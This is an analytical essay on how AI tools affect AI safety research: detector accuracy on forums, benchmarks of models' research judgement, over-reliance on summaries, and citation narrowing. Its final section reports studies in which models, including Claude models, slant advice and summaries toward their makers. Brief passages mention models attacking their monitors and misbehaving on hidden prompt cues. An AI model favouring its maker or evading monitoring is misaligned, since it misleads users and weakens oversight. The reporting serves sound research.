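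Labels leave the choice to readers, but commenters disagreed about what readers need to know. One wanted to be sure of hearing a person's own voice and saw this as separate from the quality of the argument. Another pointed out that a post gets no label if its author follows a model's faulty reasoning but writes it up in their own words, while a carefully checked post gets one if a model helped to phrase it. The labels show who probably wrote the words, which is of little help to a reader who wants to know whether the research is sound.

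Authors can see the label on their post while it is still a draft. Honest authors can then dispute a mistake before anyone else sees it, but other authors can revise the text until the label disappears.

The moderators had been using Pangram internally and called it "remarkably accurate". Their experience is better evidence about false alarms than about misses, because they never notice AI text that fools both them and the detector. The newsletter platform Substack added Pangram on 21 July, according to *Is Substack's New AI-Detection Tool Good or Bad for Writers?*, but there each reader decides whether to use it.

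### How often detectors are wrong

Pangram divides a text into windows of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI text, and flags those above 75%. A document's score is the percentage of windows flagged. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine learning conference that used Pangram to screen position papers, stresses that a score of 100% means that every window appears to contain AI text, not that a model wrote every word.

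In tests, Pangram has rarely mistaken human writing for AI writing. It flagged 1 of 5,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT in Nakajima and Mizuno's *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026). A newer version flagged 2 of 20,100 older web pages in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026).

Misses are much more common. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models rewrite 4,000 abstracts each, and ran Pangram on 400 of each model's rewrites. It labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites as fully human, but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta. Pangram's developer retired this version in September 2026, and the test included no Claude models, so the current miss rates may be quite different.

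Suppose a forum receives 4,000 human posts and 2,000 AI-written ones a year, and these error rates apply. Pangram would wrongly flag about one human post. If GPT-5 had written all the AI posts, Pangram would miss 130 of them, and they would make up 3% of the unflagged posts. If Muse-Glimmer had written them, Pangram would miss 1,595, and they would make up 29% of the unflagged posts, only slightly below the 33% AI share of all posts. A flag is therefore strong evidence of AI text in either case, but the absence of a flag may be very weak evidence that a human wrote the post.

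The miss rate depends on the model partly because detectors learn which words each model tends to use. Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors on rewrites by a company's earlier models and tested them on rewrites by its next one, with the threshold set to flag 1% of human abstracts. The detectors caught more than 85% of the rewrites for 18 of 20 new models, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary differed most from their predecessors'. Running a separate detector for each of the 23 models caught nearly all the rewrites, but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A forum that uses a detector should retest it whenever a major new model comes out.

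Not all detectors have such a low rate of false alarms. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 public detectors, but not Pangram, on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT. The share wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. Even good commercial detectors disagree. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero judged 108 of 500 articles to be human, though an older version of Pangram had labelled those 108 as AI.

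How the site uses the score also matters. LessWrong lowered its threshold for automatic rejection, which catches more AI text but must also catch at least as much human text as before. Pangram's published error rates apply to its standard settings, so they don't show how many human posts LessWrong rejects by mistake. The EA Forum has a different weak point, its "Partly AI-written" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram wrongly flagged a much larger share of pre-ChatGPT essays when "mixed" results counted as AI.

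Lightly edited text is the hardest case, because both forums allow light AI editing. NeurIPS had GPT-5.5 proofread and polish passages from ten papers that predated ChatGPT, and Pangram flagged none of them. But in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013–15 and 64% of them after light AI edits. If the true flagging rate were 64% in both tests, the chance of Pangram flagging none of the ten passages would be about 1 in 27,000. So the tests must differ in an important way, most likely in how much the models changed the text. An author who asks a model to "improve" a paragraph may get a much heavier edit than they intended.

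This uncertainty especially affects non-native speakers. The EA Forum's policy recommends AI for correcting their grammar, and authors may also use it to translate a whole post. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), Pangram 4.1's documentation lists AI translations as outside the detector's scope, so a label on a translated post is weak evidence of whether the ideas came from the author or an AI.

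NeurIPS dealt with doubtful cases by asking for evidence that doesn't depend on a detector. It rejected 178 of 969 submissions outright, some partly because the authors had declared no AI use or had submitted several suspicious papers. For another 123, it let authors submit a version history showing that they had developed the content before using AI. Forums could settle disputes the same way. LessWrong's new editor already saves earlier versions of a draft, so authors who write there have a record of their work unless they paste in a finished text.

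## Judging which research matters most

A weekly digest with room for ten posts has to leave out the rest, and software usually chooses by giving each post a score. It is easy to call any such score "importance", but it can measure four different things:

- relevance: whether a post is about the reader's question
- popularity: how many people read it, vote for it or cite it
- quality: how well its evidence and reasoning support its conclusion
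- importance: how much better people's decisions would be if they knew what it says

The invented experiment on AI monitors is highly relevant to an engineer who is about to tell a model that a monitor is watching it. Its quality is middling, because it used only 60 attempts per condition and one pair of models, and it might have only a dozen votes. It is still important, because a catch rate of 40% instead of 90% could change how the engineer sets up the system. A careful replication of a result that nobody doubts would be excellent work, and an essay about the mood in the field might collect 300 votes, but neither would be important if it changed nothing.

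Software can estimate a post's relevance by comparing texts and its popularity by counting clicks and votes. Judging its quality requires following the argument. Its importance depends mostly on facts outside the post, but also partly on its quality. A weak experiment on an important question is a good reason to run a better one, but not to act on its results.

### From comparisons to a ranking

Scores out of ten are hard to compare, because one judge's 7 may be another's 5. Many tests therefore ask which of two items is better and then turn the answers into a ranking. A common method is the Elo system, which chess players use. Each item has a rating R, and the ratings of items A and B give the expected chance that A wins:

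E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the judge decides, A's rating changes to

R_A + K(S − E)

where S is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and K sets the size of the step. B loses as many points as A gains, or the reverse. Here is an example with K = 32 and three posts that all start at 1,500.

| Verdict | Monitor experiment | Replication | Essay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment beats replication | 1,516 | 1,484 | 1,500 |
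| Experiment beats essay | 1,531 | 1,484 | 1,485 |
| Replication beats essay | 1,531 | 1,500 | 1,469 |

The experiment gains slightly fewer rating points from its second win than from its first, because its higher rating already made a win more likely. Elo doesn't need every possible comparison, which matters because the 3,300 candidates in the 2025 Shallow Review would form 5.4 million pairs. But Elo produces a ranking from any set of verdicts, including random ones, so the ranking is no evidence that the judge judges well.

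Small error rates also add up in a knockout. Suppose a judge compares eight posts this way and picks the better post in each pair 60% of the time. The best post wins all three rounds 22% of the time (0.6³), compared with 12.5% if the winner were chosen at random. If the judge is right 77% of the time, the best post wins 46% of the time.

Repeating each comparison helps only if the judge makes different mistakes each time. If the mistakes were independent, the majority of 25 verdicts from a judge that is right 60% of the time would be right 85% of the time. But a model that overrates confident writing will probably overrate it all 25 times, so repetition would make the ranking more stable without making it more accurate.

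### How TASTE works

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is the most direct test of this ability in AI safety. It measures how well models predict which of two research proposals an experienced safety researcher prefers.

The team started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for Anthropic's four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted each proposal. The team added more questions and kept 45 in total. For each question, Opus 4.6 wrote 80 new proposals. A model grader cut these to 20, and a Claude agent with some human feedback chose three, which Opus 4.6 polished to 200–250 words. One of the resulting 135 proposals is about whether a model can attack its monitoring system more successfully if it notices side effects such as delays.

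Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals. Four of them scored each set of three from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of a full-time safety researcher) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They spent about six minutes per proposal working alone and four in discussion.

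Before the discussions, researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for preferences held with strong confidence. Both discussion and strong confidence seem necessary, since agreement was 59% for strongly confident preferences before discussion and 49% for preferences after discussion regardless of confidence. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57% agreement, so discussion did more than average out random differences.

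Baig and colleagues then kept pairs of proposals that the same researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. They capped each proposal at ten appearances, which reduced the set to 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

They estimated that other researchers agreed with these 92 labels 77% of the time. Often nobody outside the original discussion had scored both proposals in a pair, so they took one outside researcher's score for each proposal and compared the two. They excluded ties, which left 85 pairs. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where the same outside researcher had scored both proposals.

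### Whether 60% is better than chance

Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, matching the labels 60% of the time. The lowest score was 41%, and the average was 52%. The standard error of Fable 5's score is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/92) ≈ 0.051

or about five percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 50% to 70%. Someone tossing a coin for each pair would do as well as Fable 5 about 4% of the time. With 19 people tossing coins, there would be an even chance that at least one of them did. The models' answers were probably less independent than coin tosses, which makes a lucky winner less likely. But the 92 pairs also share proposals, so they carry less information than 92 separate ones would.

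The evidence that Fable 5 does worse than the researchers is somewhat better, since the 17-point gap is about two and a half standard errors. However, this evidence depends heavily on four proposals that each appear in ten pairs. On the 52 pairs without them, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%, a difference smaller than its standard error.

Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, partly because Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. In the other 18 of the 92 pairs, both proposals answered the same question. Each model judged every pair twice, once with the original questions shown and once without.

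| Type of pair | Number | Fable 5 with questions | Fable 5 without questions | Other researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different questions | 74 | 69% | 61% | 76% |
| Same question | 18 | 31% | 47% | 82% |

The 69% therefore comes from the same data as the 60%, but leaves out the harder pairs and one of the two versions of the prompt. Taken alone, it is more than three standard errors above chance. But it is the highest of Fable 5's four figures, and picking the highest after seeing the results exaggerates a model's ability. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came second overall, scored 66% and 65% on the same 74 pairs, which makes some real skill more plausible.

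Changing the prompt could matter as much as changing the model. Fable 5 scored only 46% without the instructions the researchers had received. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% when asked to predict a particular researcher's preference and 62% when asked for its own. Kimi K3 reached 66% after seeing examples of earlier judgements. Anyone who tries enough prompts on 92 pairs will find one that scores well by chance.

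Newer models did not clearly do better than older ones. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 51%, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, released nine months earlier, scored 56%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41%, but that is also compatible with guessing. On a test this small, only a score below about 40% would be good evidence that a model disagrees with the researchers more often than guessing would.

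### Where the models' preferences differ

Judges were supposed to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, because all the proposals did so well enough, but models often considered it anyway. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations rested mainly on which one answered it better, compared with 5% for other pairs. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on the 18 same-question pairs by an average of 17 points. In a digest, the same habit would favour posts that closely fit the reader's request over posts the reader would have asked for had they known about them.

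Some models also gave different answers when the order of the two proposals was reversed. Reversing the order changed Qwen3.7-Max's stated probability by 25 points on average, and Fable 5's by 4. Asking in both orders and averaging the answers, as Baig and colleagues did, removes much of this problem but takes twice as many queries.

They also asked the five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more novel and which would be easier to complete. A model's importance ratings correlated strongly with its own overall preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). Its novelty ratings correlated fairly well with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with its own.

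The models could apparently tell which ideas the researchers would find original, but gave originality little weight. The models may be poor judges of importance, or the researchers may have rewarded originality more than importance, since their scale ran from typical model output to the work of an experienced researcher. The researchers never rated importance separately, so we can't tell from TASTE which explanation is right. I would be wary of calling it a test of importance.

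### Citations and hidden experiments as the answer key

Expert opinion is expensive to collect, so other tests compare models' choices with what researchers later did. *TastyBench*, a 2025 project, used citations. It started with 200 papers from early 2024 on training language models by reinforcement learning, each with at least 20 citations. It narrowed these to 38 papers on better algorithms for mathematics, coding and reasoning, and ranked them by citations per month over their first 15 months.

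A model summarised the core idea of each abstract, leaving out the results. Judge models then compared the ideas in pairs, and Elo ratings based on these comparisons gave a ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted the citation ranking poorly, even when the prompt stated that only citations mattered. Longer summaries of the methods, available for 25 of the papers, helped little. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking reached a correlation of 0.525 with the citation ranking when it was given full introductions and methods sections, but these often discuss the results.

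Citations measure popularity among people who write papers. Papers get more of them if they come from a famous team or include convenient code. A negative result that stops three groups from wasting a year may get very few, and forum posts get even fewer. The 38 papers had also all succeeded to some extent, and it may be easier to tell a success from a failure than to rank successes.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals, written by models from the literature available in 2025, with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities' broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. This method doesn't rely on citations, but it still treats whatever a field did next as correct, so a model would lose marks for spotting a problem the field had neglected.

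In a July 2026 test, models were given four recent safety papers with the main findings left in and the follow-up experiments removed. The models proposed up to 64 experiments per paper, and Claude Opus 4.8 checked which of them matched the 36 missing findings. On average, GPT-5.5 recovered 21 findings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered 19 and the more capable Fable 5 recovered 16.

The choice of paper mattered more than the choice of model. Together, the models proposed all eight missing experiments for one paper, but only two of seven for another, on models that misbehave only when a prompt contains certain cues. The other five concerned inoculation prompting, and none of the models made that connection. Some of their other ideas were sensible, such as checking whether an outsider could discover the cue without seeing the training data, but these counted as failures because they weren't among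 the paper's experiments.

Even a perfect score would show only that a model can plan the rest of a paper after someone has decided that the main finding is worth pursuing. The check for models that remembered the papers was also unreliable, as it flagged a model released in October 2025 for recognising a paper from December 2025.

### Good experiments and good questions

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) evaluates a model's choice of experiments by their results rather than by opinions. A model designs experiments for a fixed problem in AI development, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model decides what to try next. The test measures how much computing the model needs to match an expert's score. If an expert needs 23 hours of computing and the model needs ten, the model's multiplier is 2.3.

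Claude Opus 5.5 achieved that multiplier across eight tasks (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of the human attempts. Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best attempt on each task, which made the comparison demanding. At least in this kind of work, the best models now choose experiments more efficiently than experts do.

This is consistent with the poor scores on TASTE, because somebody else had chosen the problems in TasteVal, and they came with a score that showed whether an experiment had helped. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested how well models choose questions and design studies in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. If the same holds in AI safety, a model could usefully critique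 an experiment's design and still be a poor judge of whether the experiment is worth running.

Choosing what to report seems to be difficult for models too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, and holds them to the standard it sets for employees. In October 2026, the two leading models averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but none of six models met that standard on any task.

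In the research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings, which is a digest's main job. They also preferred their own output to better human work. TASTE largely avoids this bias because Opus 4.6 wrote both proposals in every pair. A ranking model might favour AI-written posts on a forum that also has human-written ones, though Hong's finding concerns models judging their own work and may not extend to text from other models.

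### What agreement with experts can show

Since experts disagree with one another, nobody should expect a model to match their labels every time. Suppose each pair has a correct answer and every researcher finds it with probability q, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

Setting this to 0.77 gives q ≈ 0.87, so a perfect judge would match about 87% of TASTE's labels. Wrong labels can't explain most of Fable 5's errors, though, because it scored only 64% on the 63 pairs where most of the outside researchers' comparisons supported the label.

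Some disagreements may have no correct answer. Baig and colleagues had a model sort 129 disagreements from the discussions by main cause. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Another 17% came from someone misreading the proposal, and 9% from someone not knowing about earlier work. A tool could help with the last two, without judging anything, by pointing to the misread sentence or the earlier paper.

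The 77% agreement between researchers may also overstate how often they are right, because all ten came from two organisations and people with similar training may share blind spots. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels and another supplied 27, so a model that learned those two people's tastes would do well on TASTE but might still be a poor adviser to everybody else. When models were given examples of earlier judgements, some of their explanations were guesses about which techniques a particular researcher liked.

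A small trial shows how poorly one group's taste can predict another's. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues generated 40 proposals with an earlier system, chose the two they liked best and entered them in the real selection for Anthropic's fellowship. The judges didn't know a model had written them. One came 37th out of 74 and the other last.

Results would be a better standard than opinions, but in safety research they can take years to arrive. Nobody can yet check whether a method for controlling far more capable systems will work. For such questions, expert judgement is still the best available standard. TASTE's main contribution may be its method for making that judgement less noisy.

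### From proposals to forum posts

A forum post could be easier to judge than a TASTE proposal because it usually reports a result, so the judge doesn't have to guess whether the idea will work. But it could also be harder to judge because it may be twenty times as long, depend on a discussion elsewhere and have a serious objection in its comments.

Models had also filtered the proposals over several rounds before any researcher saw them. This probably removed many of the weaknesses that models can recognise and left differences that they have trouble detecting. New forum posts have not been filtered this way, so a model may be much better at setting aside the worst of them than at ranking the best. An editor could use a model to set aside the worst posts, provided that somebody regularly reads a sample of them.

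There seems to be no published test of how well models judge which real forum posts matter most. One could take year-old posts, remove the authors' names and the votes, and ask researchers in each subject which posts had changed what they did. A model would then see pairs of posts and pick the one in each pair that had. With about 200 independent pairs, the test would have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model that is right 60% of the time from a coin toss, at the usual 5% threshold. If two researchers each spent half an hour on each of the 400 posts, the labelling would take 400 hours.

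## Over-reliance by researchers and by the field

A researcher who accepts a tool's answer without checking it isn't always making a mistake, because nobody has time to check everything and some errors do little harm. Over-reliance means skipping checks that the tool's error rate calls for. How much checking that is depends on what an error would cost and how long a check takes. A check pays for itself when

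p · d · L > c

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, d the share of errors that the check catches, L the loss from an error that gets through, and c the effort the check takes. If p × d × L is less than c, accepting the output without the check is justified trust. People can also trust a tool too little and reject output that would have helped them.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for c and d. Its 162 participants, all members of the public, judged answers to questions about three popular science articles, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. Each participant had the full article, three relevant passages, or another model's explanation of the answer.

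| Aid | Seconds per answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 64.7% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 40% |

The last column is an estimate from each group's average accuracy and acceptance rate. A perfect judge would have accepted 70% of the answers. People with AI explanations were the fastest, but missed most of the errors. However, the test put explanations at a disadvantage, because the prompt told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. A model that looked for mistakes might help more. People with passages did well overall, but rejected about 16% of the correct answers.

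### When checking takes as long as the work

Suppose a researcher needs 400 table entries about AI safety experiments. Filling them in by hand takes a minute each, or 6.7 hours in total. A tool fills them in almost instantly but gets 5% wrong. Checking every entry against the full text at 45.8 seconds each, then redoing the wrong ones, takes 5.4 hours, so the tool saves little more than an hour. If the tool got 30% wrong, checking and redoing would take 7.1 hours, and the researcher would have been faster without it. In general, checking everything saves time only if

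c < (1 − p) · h

where h is the time one entry takes by hand.

But not every entry needs a check. If 5% of entries are wrong and checking against the full text catches 74% of errors, that check is worthwhile only when an undetected error would waste more than about 21 minutes. Checking against passages lowers the threshold to 14 minutes. Checking with AI explanations raises it back to 21, because the check is quicker but catches far fewer errors. An error in a table used for a rough count probably wastes less than 14 minutes, while one that persuades someone to spend four months on the wrong experiment wastes far more.

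For the rough count, a sample is enough. The researcher could check 80 random entries in about an hour. If they found no errors, they could be 95% confident that the tool's error rate was below 5%, even allowing for the quarter of errors that such a check misses. Up to 20 of the 400 entries could still be wrong, but that would hardly change the count.

### Whether people open the sources

Most people who see an AI summary in an ordinary web search don't open its sources. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. The team reloaded the pages in April to see which had summaries, so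 some people may have seen something different in March. Many everyday searches also don't need checking, because a wrong answer would do almost no harm.

People may not check a chatbot's references much even when asked to judge its accuracy. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students clicked on only about 12% of them. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The study was small, and the students may have already known some of the answers, such as why leaves change colour.

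Citations can make over-reliance worse by making AI answers seem reliable. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) cites evidence that citations raise people's trust even when the citations are wrong or invented. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources made people more confident in a model's answers. Checking the sources helped people tell which answers to rely on, but they still accepted some wrong ones.

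There is less evidence on people doing academic work, and it is less worrying. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), 30 people used a social science search engine with and without AI summaries. They clicked on slightly fewer results when they had summaries, but rarely expanded the summaries to read them in full. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026), seven people translated mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Five did most of the work themselves and used AI for small suggestions. One left most of it to AI and solved only one of six problems, but also had little experience. Proof software rejects an invalid proof immediately, so checking AI output is much easier there than checking a summary of a paper.

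Some safety researchers now state how they divide this work between themselves and AI. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied whether training a model on documents about how it should behave makes it behave that way after later training. In a short statement on their use of AI, they write that AI found relevant literature, which they read themselves. AI also helped with ideas, experiments and drafting, under their supervision.

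This is a good division of labour because a bad summary can't mislead someone who reads the paper. It doesn't help with papers the AI failed to find, though. A statement like this is also hard to verify, since a reader can't tell whether the researchers read each paper in full or only its abstract.

### What people learn when a model reads for them

Even someone who checks a summary and finds it correct can learn less from it than from the sources. Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models* (2025) summarises seven experiments by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, in which 10,462 participants learned about a topic from either AI summaries or ordinary web links. Those who used AI developed shallower knowledge, even when the core facts were the same. Melumad and Yun attribute this to AI summaries sparing people the work of finding and combining sources themselves.

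In one experiment, 1,501 people rated advice that participants had written after researching with either AI summaries or web search. The raters, who didn't know which method each writer had used, found the advice based on AI summaries less helpful and less trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET (2025). But PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that the writers' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. A researcher who needs the knowledge for their own project would probably try harder.

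AI help can also hide a lack of learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial with 275 participants in which two groups had AI help with an exercise and scored higher on it than a group without AI. A later test without help showed that they had learned about as much as the group without AI (differences of −0.07 and −0.01 standard deviations). Their higher exercise scores could easily have led them to think they had learned more.

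Other experiments found harm. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used AI for mathematics problems did worse and gave up more readily once they had to work alone. A follow-up experiment tested reading comprehension, which is closer to reading papers. For the first five questions, 104 people could use GPT-5 and 97 worked alone. Everyone then answered three more without help. The paper presents this experiment as further support for its findings.

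The result also depends on what the AI summary replaces. In *ReLay* (2026), 50 people understood interactive AI summaries better than fixed, human-written ones, although the AI summaries were more than a quarter shorter. Being able to ask questions may have helped. This comparison is the relevant one for a policy adviser who was never going to read the paper, but Melumad and Yun's is closer for a researcher who would otherwise have read it. None of these studies followed researchers reading in their own field over months, so the long-term effect on their expertise is still unknown. The sensible precaution is to read in full the few papers that a project builds on and use summaries for the rest.

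### Whether shared tools narrow what a field reads

A tool can help each researcher find more relevant papers while reducing the number that the field finds as a whole. Suppose five researchers search separately and each finds an independent, random 10% of the relevant papers. Together they find about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). If they all switch to a tool that gives each of them the same 25%, each researcher finds more than twice as many papers as before, but the group finds only 25%.

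Whether this happens depends on how similar the tools' selections are. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, using 120 real papers on one machine learning topic. For each of 120 prompts, a model got the titles and abstracts of 30 randomly chosen papers and wrote a text citing at most ten. The team replaced the authors' names, shuffled the years and hid the journals and citation counts, so the models couldn't simply choose famous papers.

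The 12 papers that each model cited most received 23% to 30% of its citations. If the model had chosen at random, the top 12 would have received 15.6%, which is more than their one-tenth share of the papers because some papers always come out ahead by luck. Depending on the model, between 2 and 20 papers got no citations, despite appearing about 30 times each. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic largely favoured the same papers. The best mixture of models still had 55% of the excess concentration, so asking a second company's model would only partly solve the problem.

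Eight experts showed no such shared preference. Their top papers received 18.9% of citations on a smaller set of prompts, where random choice would have given 18.7%. But one person completed 41 of the experts' 53 prompts, so this is weak evidence about experts in general. The result also doesn't show that the experts chose better papers. The models may have agreed because some abstracts were more useful, or because all the models had learned the same pattern for what a citable paper sounds like.

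Without the limit of ten citations, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no measurable favouritism. Researchers can therefore avoid much of the problem by asking for a long list and shortening it themselves.

Models seem to favour well-known papers when they can see or remember a paper's reputation. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises experiments in which models' reference lists favoured highly cited papers, prestigious journals and recent work. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which models also favoured highly cited papers, but preferred older ones. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) cautions that studies like these can't separate the effect of a paper's reputation from that of its content. If the preference is real, it would particularly disadvantage AI safety's forum posts, which have few formal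 citations, and add to the false credit that prominent scholars get from invented references. However, differences by gender, ethnicity and country were smaller in models' reference lists than in human citations, according to *Who Gets Cited?*.

The best-known evidence that AI narrows science is about something else. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, a study in *Nature* in 2026, examined 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences. Software identified about 311,000 that used AI, and the team compared the range of subjects they covered with that of other papers. It computed an embedding for each paper in a sample and measured

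extent = maxᵢ ‖xᵢ − m‖

where xᵢ is the embedding of paper i and m is the average of the sample. This is the distance from the centre to the most unusual paper. It was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that researchers were working on the same subject without building on each other's work.

These papers mostly used AI to analyse data, often with methods much older than language models, so the study provides little evidence about tools that find or summarise literature. It also excluded computer science, where much AI safety research belongs. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Their best explanation is that AI draws researchers to subjects with plenty of data. Only 0.75% of the papers used AI, so a 4.63% gap between the two groups doesn't mean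 science as a whole shrank by that much.

### Work outside a researcher's circle

The main counterargument is that researchers already read narrowly. They follow colleagues, newsletters and whatever their forum ranks highly, and a model can point them to work they would not find through any of these. GPT-5 did this when it identified a statistical definition as an older idea from optimisation. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) also describes earlier findings consistent with a link between using language models and exploring more as an individual. But the field can narrow even as individuals explore more, as the example of the five researchers shows.

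Biology offers better evidence that AI can broaden a field. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, provided structures for many proteins that had no known structure. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that basic research on these proteins then rose by 15% to 40% relative to proteins whose structures were already known, but found no similar shift in early drug development.

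AlphaFold's effect fits Hao and colleagues' explanation, although it isn't a literature tool. If AI draws people to subjects with plenty of data, it can also draw them to neglected subjects by providing the missing data. A search tool that indexes old forum posts could do the same for arguments that academic search engines don't cover. One that indexes only well-cited papers would more likely have the opposite effect.

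### When the literature criticises the tool's maker

AI safety has a conflict of interest that most fields don't. Many of its papers report faults in models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and researchers often use those companies' models to find and summarise the papers. In their statement, Baines and colleagues don't name the AI they used to search for literature, although their paper questions a method that Anthropic researchers have promoted.

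There is good evidence that some models favour their makers. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They measured partiality on a scale where 0 means that a company's models treat it like any other company, and 1 means that they are always entirely favourable about it and entirely unfavourable about the others.

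| Company | Partiality of its models |
| --- | --- |
| xAI | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek | 0.08 |
| Anthropic | 0.05 |
| OpenAI | 0.04 |
| Alibaba, Meta, Google | No clear evidence of partiality |

Most of these effects are too small to notice in a single answer. For each of the four companies whose models were partial, the newest model was the least partial. That could mean the problem is shrinking, or that newer models are better at recognising a test.

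A second experiment, from *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), is closer to literature search. A user with an interesting job was deciding whether to accept a duller, better-paid one, and asked only for titles and short summaries of research papers that would help. The researchers varied which companies were involved. Claude Fable 5 listed a paper on how employees can reshape their jobs in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. The paper is usually an argument for accepting the offer, and the model's summaries of it leaned further in that direction when the offer came from Anthropic.

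All the Claude models in this test favoured Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no bias, and Google's were slightly biased against Google. Betley and colleagues mainly used Claude while developing their tests, so the results aren't a fair ranking of companies. Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 55% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 6% when the user already worked there. Most other models did so in less than 1% of answers.

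The bias seems to depend partly on names. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to match good and bad words with the names of AI models. GPT-4o showed no preference for its own name when nothing in the prompt identified it. When the prompt told it it was Gemini, it preferred Gemini. Users of ordinary chatbots can't easily avoid the bias by hiding or changing the model's identity, because the company's instructions usually identify it.

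Betley and colleagues asked coding agents to grade sets of four answers, all from the same model but labelled with different models' names. The agents favoured answers labelled with the names of more capable models and, less consistently, those labelled with names from their own company. This bias came from the labels, so it is separate from models' preference for their own output. Asking for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex, while telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. Someone comparing safety papers could similarly replace "Claude" and "GPT" with "Model A" and "Model B" before asking for summaries, though a model may still recognise a well-known paper.

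None of these experiments had a model summarise safety research that criticises its maker, so the size of the bias in that case is unknown. A simple test would be to take papers that report a fault in one company's model, swap the company names, and compare the summaries. Until someone runs it, the evidence from news stories and career advice justifies some caution. The conflict can also arise in projects the company has no part in. For example, Claude wrote the whole Longterm Wiki, including its profiles of organisations.

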